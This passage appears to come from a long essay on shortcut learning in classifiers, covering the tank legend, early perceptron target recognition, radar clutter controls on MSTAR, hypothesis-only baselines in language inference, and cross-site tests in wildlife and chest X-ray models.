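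The versions disagree on almost every detail. In the Dreyfus article, the tanks were photographed in sunshine and the empty woods under cloud, while many later versions reverse this. The date ranges from the 1960s to the Gulf War, and the tanks are American, Soviet or plywood. The feature the network picked up on may be cloud, shadow or the time of day, and Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, said it was a difference in how two rolls of film had been developed. In some versions the network fails on the first photographs it has not seen before, which sounds more like memorisation, a fault that a test on unseen photographs from the same source would have caught.

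The story may have started with a question at a talk. The computer scientist Edward Fredkin wrote in 2013 that he had attended a meeting in Los Angeles about half a century earlier, where a speaker described training a "random net" to detect tanks in a picture. Fredkin said that the picture with the tanks was obviously from a sunny day and the one without them from a cloudy day. He suggested that the net had merely learned to tell a bright picture from a dim one, but he did not claim that anybody had checked this.

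Branwen suspects that the talk was about work by Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall, who published *Recognition System Design by Statistical Analysis* in 1964. This is plausible, but Fredkin named no speaker. Kanal and Randall built a system of threshold units to recognise tanks in aerial photographs. Each unit switches on when a weighted sum of its inputs is large enough. The first layer took its inputs from small, overlapping patches of the image, and two further levels combined the results. They set the weights by statistical estimation rather than by the repeated correction normally used to train a neural network.

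They also processed the images with a Laplacian, an operation that measures how far each point differs in brightness from its surroundings. In a common digital form, where I is the brightness at a point,

L(x, y) = I(x+1, y) + I(x−1, y) + I(x, y+1) + I(x, y−1) − 4·I(x, y)

If the whole photograph becomes brighter by an amount c, the four neighbours add 4c and the last term subtracts 4c, so L stays the same. Kanal and several colleagues had written in a 1962 report on the preliminary studies that the operation "eliminates absolute brightness scale". A system that received only the result could not have relied on overall brightness, the explanation Fredkin suggested. It might still have responded to the edges of shadows, so this step alone does not rule out all effects of the weather. However, Branwen judges that the photographs appear to have been taken in similar light.

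Neither the 1964 paper nor Kanal's recollections from 1991 mention a failure. Kanal remembered that the method had worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports, after which the promised money went to a group working on optical filtering. This is his memory of his own project, and secrecy could have hidden a later failure. Still, the researchers on the only known project that resembles the tank story deliberately guarded against the mistake it describes.

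An author can therefore use the tank story to explain what a shortcut is, as long as readers know that it is probably a legend. The story is not evidence that an army ever accidentally trained a network to detect clouds, or of how well early neural networks worked.

### Silhouettes and real photographs

The documented work on automatic target recognition (ATR) from those years shows a different problem. Machines did well on simplified pictures, but their developers knew that these pictures were very different from the photographs the machines would have to handle.

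In the early 1960s the CIA's photo interpreters could not keep up with the film from spy planes and satellites. *Undercover Algorithm* (O'Connor, 2023) recounts from declassified papers how the interpreters' organisation, the National Photographic Interpretation Center (NPIC), tried from 1963 to 1966 to turn the Perceptron into a useful aid. The Perceptron was a learning machine invented by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt. The first model, the Mark I, had a "retina" of 20 by 20 light sensors, and training adjusted the weights that linked their combined signals to an answer.

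Murray's *Perceptron Applications in Photo Interpretation* (1961) gives the most detailed account of what the perceptron could do with military shapes. The experiments, at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, began with letters of the alphabet. A machine trained on X detected every X, but it also gave the "X" response to 59 per cent of the other letters, including every E and every O. These errors would not have shown up in the detection rate alone, which was perfect.

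Murray then moved on to shapes from aerial photographs. The retina registered only black or white, at such low resolution that an ordinary aerial photograph became "an unintelligible hodgepodge of black spots". (Murray, who worked with the machine, is clear that it could not perceive shades of grey, although O'Connor writes that it could.) So Murray's team traced objects from photographs, filled in the outlines and projected the silhouettes. They used a second projector to add lines or dots that imitated a confusing background.

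After training on the silhouette of a ship, the machine detected it in 12 out of 12 positions on a plain background and in 20 out of 24 trials where the background had lines or dots. It also reported a ship in 3 of the 24 trials that showed only lines or dots. In another experiment, it had to detect an aircraft inside a revetment, a protective bank of earth. It detected the target in 11 out of 12 trials and gave only two false alarms in 36 trials that showed an aircraft alone, an empty revetment or a group of sheds and trenches. Because some of these trials showed an empty revetment, the machine could not have passed by detecting revetments alone.

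These results cover a narrow range of conditions. The ship and the revetment always appeared upright, and each test used the same silhouette as in training. Murray allowed rotation only for a regular pattern of dots that represented a farm of storage tanks. The machine recognised the full pattern every time at the original size, but only 40 per cent of the time when the image shrank to six-tenths of that size, and 20 per cent against a dense background of lines.

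Later tests on silhouettes produced even better scores. The CIA's *Report on Perceptron and Conflex Concerning Automated Image Recognition* (1963) reports that the system correctly classified 444 of 450 artificial images of aircraft, ships, buildings and tanks. By the kind of calculation used for the vehicle detector, the error rate on further images of this sort is probably below 3 per cent. The test included no objects in real photographs, so this estimate does not cover them. The images imitated what a separate program was supposed to produce by finding an object, cutting it out of its background and turning it to a standard position. The Cornell researchers considered finding the object by far the most difficult part. In a paper in the same file, they warned that they had too little data on such artificial patterns to make any explicit statement about the system's capability.

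Irwin (2024) argues in *Artificial Worlds and Perceptronic Objects* that institutions in this period had decided what counted as a target before anyone looked for one. In the silhouette tests, that decision was built into the test material, because somebody had already picked out the object and removed almost everything else.

John Cain, who ran research and development at NPIC, saw the main limitation early. In a June 1963 programme that O'Connor quotes, Cain's staff wrote that all such machines seemed to need images in a standard size and orientation. The CIA's *Research and Development Project Approval Request for an Automatic Target Recognition Study* (1965) similarly states that the computer would probably not recognise an unknown object unless it was in the same orientation, and in the same part of the picture, as the objects used in training. Murray had reported success with ships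 anywhere in the field of view, so the restriction on position may have depended on the training. The Cornell researchers wrote in the 1963 file that they had not yet established how well their system coped with small shifts.

The CIA's remedy was a device that would turn and shift each image into a standard position before the computer classified it. In 1965 a contractor was testing the device on photographs that included US Army tanks. The pictures differed in orientation, contrast, shadow and concealment, so whoever chose them had evidently thought about lighting. The tests were unfinished when the CIA described them, and its officials expected an operational system in about two years if the next study went well.

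Officials were less confident by January 1966. In the CIA's *Automatic Target Recognition Program* (1966), a contract paper, they wrote that machine recognition of targets in aerial photographs was feasible and that every existing prototype met some of the objectives. But they found "serious deficiencies" when they compared the prototypes with operational requirements. The machines processed film too slowly, and their resolution and brightness range were too low. They also could not handle the many variations in a target's appearance and were not accurate enough. According to O'Connor, the new contract ended NPIC's work on the Perceptron, and the Mark I went to the Smithsonian in 1967.

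None of these papers describes a machine that passed by using a shortcut. The silhouette scores were probably sound for silhouettes. The agency compared the prototypes with its operational needs and kept the programme in research, rather than taking the scores as proof that the machines could read real film. A buyer who had seen only the score of 444 out of 450 would have found it much harder to judge whether the machines were ready for operational use.

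### How often it happens

Some modern cases are better attested than the tank story. Branwen reproduces one from the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, whose project trained a classifier on photographs of 54 kinds of insect. Student workers photographed the specimens in alcohol, one kind at a time, and the bubbles in the alcohol differed from day to day. The classifier was surprisingly accurate, but a saliency map, which marks the parts of an image that most affect the answer, showed that its answers depended on the bubbles, not the insects. Dietterich made this mistake even though he knew the tank story. In a competition to identify fish, a contestant's system did very well at first but failed on the organisers' validation photographs, because in the earlier photographs the kind of fish could be predicted from the boat.

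A single case like this proves that competent people can get a high score for the wrong reason. Investigators can also learn a method from it, such as Pfungst's alternating trials. But no number of such cases gives a failure rate, because nobody knows how many systems they came from. Unnoticed shortcuts go unreported, so a count of known cases is too low. But few people tell stories about classifiers that worked for the right reasons, so shortcuts can also seem more common than they are. Anecdotes can neither confirm nor refute Branwen's belief that biased datasets seldom ruin systems in real use. To estimate a rate, investigators would have to choose a set of systems before knowing which were faulty, then test them all.

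## Tests that hide the object: radar target recognition and reading tasks

Researchers can look for shortcuts with a partial-input control, which removes the evidence that the task should need. They do not have to wait for an anecdote or guess which cue the model is using. The control requires little more than another round of training, so they can run it on any dataset, including one that nobody suspects. In radar target recognition, researchers using this control have repeatedly found that a network can identify a vehicle from an image with the vehicle cut out.

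### How the control works

The vehicle detector's answer should depend on the vehicle, so the developer covers the vehicle in every photograph, in both the training half and the test half. The empty scenes get patches of the same size in similar places, because otherwise the patch would reveal which photographs had contained a vehicle. The developer then trains a new system from scratch on the covered training photographs, tests it on the covered test photographs, and compares its score with the 50 out of 100 expected from guessing. A new system that learned to go by darkness would still score 100.

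The guessing level depends on how common each answer is. If 85 per cent of the test items have the same answer, a system that always gives that answer scores 85 per cent. Researchers call this score the majority baseline, and a partial-input score means little until it is compared with that baseline.

### The MSTAR radar images

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) builds a detailed picture of the ground from radar echoes collected by a moving aircraft or satellite. It works at night and through cloud, but its pictures are hard to read without training, which is one reason armed forces want to automate reading them. A SAR picture of a vehicle has three parts: the vehicle itself, which appears as a cluster of bright points; a dark shadow behind it, where the radar beam does not reach; and the surrounding ground, called clutter.

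The usual test images come from MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition), a US military research programme of the 1990s. The standard experiment uses ten vehicles, including tanks, armoured personnel carriers, a truck and a bulldozer. Developers train on 3,671 small images taken with the radar pointing 17 degrees below the horizontal, and test on 3,203 taken at 15 degrees. Modern networks identify about 99 per cent of the test images correctly.

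The change of angle makes the test look harder than it is. Masarik, Kreucher and colleagues (2022) report in *End-to-End ATR Leveraging Deep Learning* that the two sets of images show the same vehicles on the same patches of ground. The aircraft collected them on successive passes with the same sensor. Camus, Le Barbu and Monteux (2022) add in *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models* that the vehicles had the same equipment and that the radar viewed them from almost the same compass directions. If each vehicle stays on its own patch of grass, a network can learn to identify the vehicle from the grass around it.

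Radar researchers have known about this since at least 2004, when R. Schumacher and K. Rosenbach published *ATR of Battlefield Targets by SAR*. The paper compared results on MSTAR with results on radar images from the British company QinetiQ, in which the vehicles were off-centre and the clutter was stronger. According to *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026), this paper and a 2005 paper by Schumacher and J. Schiller showed that several recognition methods scored highly on MSTAR by using the clutter that the training and test images share. Both papers warned against extrapolating MSTAR results to real conditions.

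Researchers kept using MSTAR anyway. Masarik and colleagues got more than 70 per cent accuracy from clutter alone on the ten-vehicle test. Shaya repeated the control with ConvNeXt-Small, a fairly modern image network, and averaged each result over three random seeds. Setting the central 96 by 96 pixels of each 128 by 128 image to zero left only a 16-pixel frame of ground, yet networks trained on these frames identified the vehicle correctly 73.3 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. Setting only the central 64 by 64 pixels to zero gave almost the same accuracy, 74.9 per cent, so the clue is spread through the clutter rather than just in a fringe around the vehicle.

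Researchers have only partly identified the clue. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, found that the brightness of the vehicle relative to the ground clutter differed between vehicle types, and that these differences were much the same in the training and test images. When they rescaled the clutter so that this ratio no longer depended on vehicle type, the networks relied on the clutter less, but large networks still used it, apparently by recognising its texture.

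The vehicle alone is also enough for a high score. Shaya's networks got 98.5 per cent right when they saw only the central 64 by 64 pixels, against 99.1 per cent for the whole image. Dong, Han and colleagues (2023) cropped more tightly, to about the size of the vehicle, in *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer*, and their networks did better on the crop than on the whole image. MSTAR is therefore much like the two hundred photographs, where either shape or darkness was enough to pass.

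### A cue that suffices and a cue that a system uses

A partial-input control involves training a new network, and its score describes that network and the data. If the new network scores 73 per cent using only the clutter, the clutter contains enough information to reach that score. The network the buyer is considering was trained on whole images and may have learned the clutter, the vehicle or a mixture. In each case it would score about 99 per cent on whole images. The control gives the buyer good reason to think a shortcut more likely, but it does not show that this network uses one.

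To find out, investigators have to experiment on the original network. In *Explainability of Deep SAR ATR Through Feature Analysis*, Belloni, Aouf and colleagues trained a network of an older design on whole MSTAR images, then blacked out parts of the test images without retraining the network.

| Parts left visible | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Vehicle, shadow and clutter | 98% |
| Vehicle and clutter | 65% |
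| Vehicle and shadow | 33% |
| Shadow and clutter | 27% |
| Vehicle only | 34% |
| Clutter only | 23% |
| Shadow only | 16% |

Hiding the clutter reduced performance almost as much as hiding the vehicle. Shaya's networks had learned to recognize targets from little more than the vehicle, but this network, which had always had the clutter to rely on, could not.

The network had never seen a vehicle on a black background, so the result doesn't establish that it relied on the clutter for most of its answers. Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) explain this problem for language models in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, and it applies equally to radar. When a trained system gets only part of its usual input, its behaviour may change because it needed the missing part or because the input is now unlike anything in its training. Belloni and colleagues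 suspect that hiding the shadow had the least effect because shadows are already nearly black, and they suggest filling the gaps with values that resemble clutter. They also point out that some radar echoes bounce between the vehicle and the ground, so the area marked as clutter may contain information about the vehicle's shape.

The results for single vehicles are just as hard to interpret. The network recognised the BTR-70 personnel carrier in 98 per cent of images when it saw the vehicle and clutter, but in only 5 per cent when it saw the vehicle and shadow, which suggests that it relied on the clutter. It correctly identified the ZIL truck 97 per cent of the time with the truck hidden, but Belloni and colleagues think "ZIL" may be its answer when it is unsure. It recognised the ZSU anti-aircraft gun 99 per cent of the time from the vehicle alone, but the accuracy figures cannot rule out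 that it answered "ZSU" to most vehicles on a black background.

Li and colleagues summarise experiments of this type with the Shapley value, a method from game theory for sharing out credit among players who cooperate. The idea is to reveal the three parts of the image one at a time, in each of the six possible orders, and to average how much the score rises when a given part appears. With v for the score, and C, V and S for clutter, vehicle and shadow, the credit for clutter is

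φ(C) = ⅓[v(C) − v(nothing)] + ⅙[v(C,V) − v(V)] + ⅙[v(C,S) − v(S)] + ⅓[v(C,V,S) − v(V,S)]

As an illustration, suppose that a completely black image would score about 10 per cent, because the network has to give some answer. Belloni and colleagues' figures then give the clutter

⅓(23 − 10) + ⅙(65 − 34) + ⅙(27 − 16) + ⅓(98 − 33) = 33 points

out of the 88 that separate a black image from a whole one. The vehicle gets 41.5 points and the shadow 13.5.

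Li and colleagues applied the method to eight networks, using each network's internal score for the right answer instead of its accuracy. The clutter's share of the credit ranged from 27 to 50 per cent. ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-Tiny had test accuracies of 98.0 and 98.2 per cent, but the clutter's share was 38 per cent for ResNet-50 and 50 per cent for ConvNeXt-Tiny. A buyer comparing the two accuracies would not see this difference. The method covers the hidden parts with artificial noise, so the results may still reflect how the networks respond to unfamiliar inputs, although it is less obvious why that should affect one network so much more than another.

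Replacing the background with other real ground is a cleaner test than blacking it out. Shaya cites an experiment by Geng and colleagues in which accuracy on MSTAR fell to between 50 and 60 per cent when they swapped the clutter in the test images. The images still showed the vehicle on ordinary ground, though perhaps with a visible seam. A network that relied on the vehicle should have kept most of its accuracy, so the drop is much better evidence that the clutter influenced the answers.

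### Forty civilian vehicles and a change of scene

A larger and more varied dataset may not solve the problem. ATRNet-STAR, which Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) first presented under another name in *NUDT4MSTAR*, covers 40 types of civilian vehicle in five scenes: city, factory, woodland, sandstone and bare soil. The researchers knew about the MSTAR problem, so in the city and factory scenes they moved the vehicles around during collection to prevent any type from always appearing against the same background.

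Shaya ran the control on this dataset too, blacking out an 80-by-80-pixel square centred on the vehicle. The square was the same size in every image, so its size could not reveal the vehicle's size. But the vehicles were not always in the middle of the image, so the square's position might have revealed some vehicle types. Shaya therefore trained further networks on the square's outline alone, without the radar image. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The MSTAR column uses the 96-pixel square for "surroundings only".

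| What the network saw | MSTAR | ATRNet-STAR, same scenes | ATRNet-STAR, new scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 99.1 | 90.8 | 22.8 |
| Surroundings only | 73.3 | 63.3 | 6.9 |
| Vehicle only | 98.5 | 87.3 | 30.8 |
| Position of the square only | – | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Guessing | 10.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

In the same-scenes test, accuracy from the surroundings alone was 63.3 per cent, 25 times the guessing level. The position of the square explains very little of this. Moving the vehicles evidently did not remove the background clue, perhaps partly because the dataset's makers split the images at random, with 70 per cent for training and 30 per cent for testing. Shaya notes that images of one vehicle from neighbouring directions are near-duplicates, and a random split puts some of them in training and others in testing. A network could then recognise the spot where a van had been standing, even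 if the van stood in several spots across the collection.

For the new-scenes test, the networks trained on the two simple scenes, sandstone and bare soil, and the test images came from the other three. This held-out context provides evidence that the networks use the surroundings, which the control alone cannot. Whole-image networks got 96.8 per cent right on fresh images from the training scenes and 22.8 per cent on the new scenes. Networks that had seen only the square around the vehicle got 30.8 per cent on the new scenes and did better than the whole-image networks in all three. Seeing the surroundings should have made no difference if the whole-image networks had ignored them, but it lowered accuracy on the new scenes by 8 percentage points.

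A learned shortcut seems the more likely explanation for at least part of the loss, although a busy factory yard might confuse any recogniser, even one that had never learned to use the background. Networks that saw only the surroundings scored 75.6 per cent on the training scenes and 6.9 per cent on the new ones, barely more than the position of the square gave, so the background clue was almost worthless outside the scenes where the networks learned it.

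This is not the whole explanation, since removing the surroundings recovered only 8 of the 74 points that the whole-image networks lost. The "vehicle only" images still included some background. A typical vehicle in this dataset fits in a box of 45 by 45 pixels, and about two-thirds of the visible square was ground or shadow, so some of the shortcut may have survived. A vehicle's own echoes may also look different among walls and fences. Cutting away the background would not be enough to make the system work in a new city.

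Shaya also tested SARATR-X, a foundation model for radar. Its developers had trained it on about 180,000 radar images, mostly by hiding pieces of an image and having the model fill them in, whereas ConvNeXt had started from ordinary photographs. On whole images the two models were practically equal, at 99.1 per cent each on MSTAR and 91.3 against 90.8 on ATRNet-STAR. With the vehicle removed, SARATR-X scored 5.9 points higher on MSTAR and 4.2 higher on ATRNet-STAR, and it was ahead with every seed, although training on radar images might be expected to make a model rely more on the vehicle.

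Shaya concludes that SARATR-X relies on the background more. The experiment supports only the weaker claim that SARATR-X can use the background more effectively when it has nothing else to use. The new scenes give a more direct comparison. Including the surroundings lowered SARATR-X's score by 9.3 points (from 26.1 per cent on the vehicle alone to 16.8 on whole images) and ConvNeXt's by 8.0, a small difference. Either way, training on radar images did not eliminate reliance on the background, and the ordinary test score did not reveal it.

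Another experiment in the same paper varied the radar's downward viewing angle while keeping the amount of training data fixed. When the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away from the test angle, accuracy averaged 57 per cent. It fell to 39 per cent at 30 degrees and 26 per cent at 45 degrees. Adding training angles helped only when they were closer to the test angle.

The angle itself can become a shortcut. Shaya trained networks on 30 vehicle types at both 15 and 60 degrees and on ten other types at 15 degrees only. At 60 degrees, the networks recognised those ten types 9.0 per cent of the time, compared with 22.4 per cent for networks that had seen no vehicles from that angle. They assigned 89.5 per cent of the images to one of the 30 familiar types, where random guessing would have assigned 75 per cent. They seem to have learned that any image taken from 60 degrees must show one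 of the vehicles they had already seen from that angle. An operator would get the name of a known vehicle, with no sign of an error.

### Judging two sentences after reading one

In 2018 two groups of language researchers independently ran the same control on a reading task called natural language inference. A system gets two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and has to say whether, given the premise, the hypothesis must be true (entailment), must be false (contradiction) or could be either (neutral). Nobody should be able to do this without the premise. Researchers regarded the task as a good test of language understanding because it seems to require so many kinds of reasoning.

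Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone (*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, 2018). On SNLI, a collection of about 570,000 sentence pairs, it chose the right label 67 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI, a successor with more varied texts, it scored about 53 per cent, compared with 35 per cent for the most common label.

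The clues came from how people wrote the sentences. Paid workers saw a photo caption and had to write one hypothesis for each label. For a contradiction, many of them used "nobody" or "no", or said that somebody was sleeping, which rules out most activities. "Cat" was also a sign of contradiction, probably because so many captions were about dogs. For an entailment, they replaced "dog" with "animal", and for a neutral sentence, they added a purpose, which made it longer. Some of these habits can be traced to the instructions, where the sample premise was about two dogs running through a field and the sample entailment was "There are animals outdoors."

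Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, took ten datasets of sentence pairs and tested a classifier that read only one sentence from each pair. On six datasets it clearly beat the majority baseline, which is the score from always guessing the most common label. On one of these six it scored 86.6 per cent, while the best published result from systems that read both sentences was 80.6. On the other four it did no better than the baseline. The baseline on one of those four was 85 per cent, so a score in the eighties there would have proved very little.

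*Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that one-sentence classifiers also do well on pairs written by language models. A classifier trained on one model's sentences works better on another model's than on the human-written sentences in SNLI, so the models' writing may share some patterns. Researchers have since run a similar control on language models themselves, giving them the options of a multiple-choice question without the question.

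Gururangan and colleagues then argued that the leading systems of the time relied heavily on these clues. They divided the SNLI test into "easy" pairs, which their one-sentence classifier had got right, and "hard" pairs, which it had got wrong. The best of three systems that read both sentences scored 93.4 per cent on the easy pairs and 72.7 per cent on the hard ones. The easy pairs certainly inflated its overall score of 86.5 per cent. But the one-sentence classifier scored zero on the hard pairs by definition, and a system that worked the same way would also have done very badly on them. The best system's 72.7 per cent suggests that it often made some use of the premise.

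Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested whether a model trained on full sentence pairs ignores the premise. They took 300 SNLI pairs that a model given only the hypothesis or a simple word-counting model had labelled correctly. They kept each hypothesis but rewrote the premise so that the correct label changed. For the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert," the original premise had her walking the ox in a green field, and the new one had the ox carrying her through the Sahara. A system that ignored the premise would keep its old answers and get nearly all of these pairs wrong. RoBERTa, a language model trained on the ordinary two-sentence data, got about 73 per cent right on average. It was weakest on pairs that had changed from neutral to entailment, at 42 per cent.

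Elazar and colleagues automated the idea by replacing the premise with one from another pair, chosen at random. The right label is then almost always neutral, which they confirmed by hand on samples. If a system answered "entailment" or "contradiction" before the swap and gives the same answer after it, it was probably not using the premise. They applied this method to 15 models and ten datasets, including some with questions about texts or images. Their results were more mixed than Srikanth and Rudinger's, and how much the models relied on one part of the input depended mainly on the dataset. GPT-3, an early large language model, relied less on the premise as the researchers added more worked examples to its prompt, even though its accuracy on the test rose.

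These experiments support the same distinction as the radar ones. The one-sentence classifiers proved that a system could pass much of the test without reading the premise, but researchers had to alter the premises to find out whether a given system was reading them. RoBERTa mostly was. The MSTAR networks seem to have relied more on the clutter than RoBERTa did on the single sentence, judging by what happened when researchers swapped the clutter. Nobody could have predicted this difference from the partial-input scores, because RoBERTa's one-sentence version scored 70 per cent on SNLI, close to the 73 per cent that Shaya's networks got from the frame of grass.

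A test can still contain shortcuts even when the partial-input score is low. In SNLI, the premise contains every word of the hypothesis in 8.8 per cent of the entailments but in only 0.2 per cent of the other pairs. A system could exploit that overlap without understanding either sentence, and a classifier that sees only one sentence can't detect it. In the radar images, hiding the surroundings does not remove any shortcut on the vehicle itself. The MSTAR test images show the same individual T-72 tanks as the training images, with the same fittings. A network may therefore have learned those particular tanks rather than the T-72 in general, and checking this would require images of a different T-72.

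## Tests in new places and with new equipment

Images of a different T-72, taken on other ground with another radar, would form a held-out context. Developers can sometimes test on a held-out context without collecting new data. If a collection already covers several hospitals, camera sites, months or sensors, they can train on some and test on the others.

### Splitting by context

The developer has to put all the data from each context in either the training set or the test set. Suppose the developer of the vehicle detector takes 20 photographs in each of ten woods. Every photograph from five of the woods shows a vehicle, and no photograph from the other five does. A system could learn to recognise each wood, perhaps from a fallen trunk, and remember whether it had vehicles.

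If the developer picks 100 of the 200 photographs at random for the test, the chance that all 20 from a given wood end up in the test is less than one in a million. The training set therefore almost certainly includes photographs from every wood, so the system can score 100 out of 100 without recognising a vehicle. If the developer instead trains on eight woods and tests on the other two, one of each kind, the system can't rely on having memorised the woods and has to guess. The developer can test on every wood this way by training five systems, each with a different pair of woods left out.

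Testers should report the score for each context, or at least the worst one beside the average. A detector that gets 98, 97, 96, 95 and 54 per cent right in five new woods averages 88, which is not close to its score in any of them. A good result also proves less when the test covers few contexts. If the detector had passed in all five woods, and they were a random sample of the woods where the buyer will use it, it could still fail in up to about 45 per cent of the buyer's woods (at 95 per cent confidence, since 0.55^5 ≈ 0.05). More photographs from the same five woods would not reduce that upper limit.

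Foundation models make it harder to keep a test context out of the training data. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) points out that datasets gathered from across the web cover so many kinds of image that they may already include the supposedly new one.

### Animals at new camera sites

Wildlife camera traps suit this kind of test well because each stays in one place and takes a picture when it detects heat or movement, so the background hardly changes and no photographer chooses the shot. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) used 57,868 images from 20 camera locations in the American Southwest. They trained a system on images from ten locations, tested it on nine others and used the last one to choose between versions.

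To make the test at the familiar locations fair, the researchers trained on images from even days and tested on images from odd days. Splitting the images at a single date would have meant training and testing in different seasons, with different vegetation and animals. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers when every image contained an animal.

| What the system saw | Familiar locations | New locations |
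|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 19.1 | 41.0 |
| Only a box around the animal | 8.1 | 19.6 |

The error rate more than doubled at new locations, although the region and the species were the same. The mix of animals differed from camera to camera, so a system could score better by recognising the camera and guessing the animals usually found there. Cropping the image to the animal should make that harder, and it cut the gap from 22 percentage points to 11. But the error rate still more than doubled with cropped images, so the scenery probably doesn't explain all of the gap. Lighting, distance and viewing angle also differ between cameras, and they affect how the animal looks.

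Because region and species stayed the same, Beery and colleagues can attribute the loss to the change of location. A buyer on another continent needs a harsher test. *WildIng* (2026) uses these American images alongside others from the Serengeti, where habitat, species and cameras all differ. This is closer to what such a buyer would face, but it makes a failure harder to explain. The Serengeti images are also somewhat selected, because they include only single animals that a detection program found with more than 70 per cent confidence. Newer networks can still do much worse in a new place. In 2026, Shaya's radar networks fell from 97 to 23 per cent in new scenes.

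### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) give a clear medical example in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained models on the NIH and Mount Sinai images, separately and together, and never divided one patient's images between training and test data. This prevented a model from passing the test by memorising patients, but it could still pass by recognising hospitals.

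The scores are areas under the curve (AUC). An AUC is the probability that the system ranks a randomly chosen patient with the disease above a randomly chosen patient without it, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

| Training data | Test: NIH | Test: Mount Sinai | Test: both pooled | Test: Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
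| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on data from both Mount Sinai and the NIH scored 0.931 on the pooled test from the same two hospitals, and a developer would advertise that score. It scored 0.815 in Indiana, but it also scored only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH when each was tested separately.

The pooled score is higher because 34.2 per cent of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2 per cent at the NIH. About 92 per cent of the pneumonia cases in the pooled test therefore came from Mount Sinai, and about 80 per cent of the other images came from the NIH. A rule that calls every Mount Sinai image more suspicious than every NIH image, and treats images from the same hospital as ties, gets

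AUC ≈ 0.92 × 0.80 + ½ (0.92 × 0.20 + 0.08 × 0.80) = 0.86

Zech and colleagues calculated 0.861 for this rule, which uses no information about the patient's lungs. The rule does not work within a single hospital, so scoring the two hospitals separately would have exposed the problem without any images from Indiana.

A network could follow such a rule. Zech and colleagues trained one to identify the hospital, and it was right for 99.95 per cent of the NIH images. It used the metal tokens that technicians place in the picture to mark left and right, but most other parts of the image also indicated which hospital it came from.

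To test whether the difference in disease rates caused the inflated scores, the researchers built five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. The overall rate of pneumonia was 5 per cent in every set, and only the split of cases between the hospitals changed.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC, both hospitals pooled | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
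| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the networks did on the same-source test. Their scores on the Indiana data did not improve and apparently fell, but the decline is uncertain because those data contained only 39 cases of pneumonia, giving each score a margin of error of almost 0.1. The evidence for a gap between the two columns is much stronger. The gap was statistically significant in all four unbalanced sets and absent in the balanced one.

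In the first table, networks trained at a single hospital did not do significantly worse in Indiana, but a test with only 39 cases could easily miss a real drop in performance.

A hospital that trains a system only on its own patients still has this problem. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell emergency-department X-rays from ward X-rays every time, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41 per cent against 33). The researchers then found that the two departments used scanners from different makers and that one of them stored its images with the colours inverted. Another department in the same hospital may therefore be a useful held-out context.

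### COVID-19 X-rays

In early 2020 many groups trained networks to detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays. Few positive images were available, so developers took them from one collection and the negative images from another. Any feature that identified the collection therefore also identified the diagnosis. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, recreated this set-up with 408 positive images, mostly from scientific publications and websites, and 112,120 negative ones from the NIH. They built a second dataset from hospitals around Valencia in Spain, hoping that positives and negatives from one region would differ less.

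Networks trained on either dataset had an AUC above 0.99 on held-back images from the same dataset, but 0.76 and 0.70 on images from the other. Their advantage over guessing, which gives an AUC of 0.5, fell by half or slightly more. Using a single region did not help much, perhaps because the Spanish negatives came from one hospital and the positives came from several, at different times.

A drop like this could have causes other than shortcuts, so DeGrave and colleagues checked other explanations. Simpler networks had the same problem. The positive images from publications might have shown more obvious disease than the Spanish ones, but the drop remained when the researchers counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it. Swapping the left-right markers between a positive and a negative image also changed the networks' answers far more than swapping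 random patches of the same size. These checks are strong evidence that the networks used shortcuts, although they do not establish that shortcuts caused the entire drop.

The criticised models probably affected few patients. The Allen School (2021), the University of Washington department where the researchers worked, quotes DeGrave as saying that clinical use was "rare or nonexistent". At least one model had reached several hospitals, though possibly only for research.

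A model can also perform worse on later images from the same institution. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, report that a COVID-19 network had an AUC of 0.76 on patients from February 2020 to February 2021 and 0.67 on a second set that ran until January 2022. The two periods overlap, so the passage of time may not be the only cause.

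### A missile recogniser that was confident and wrong

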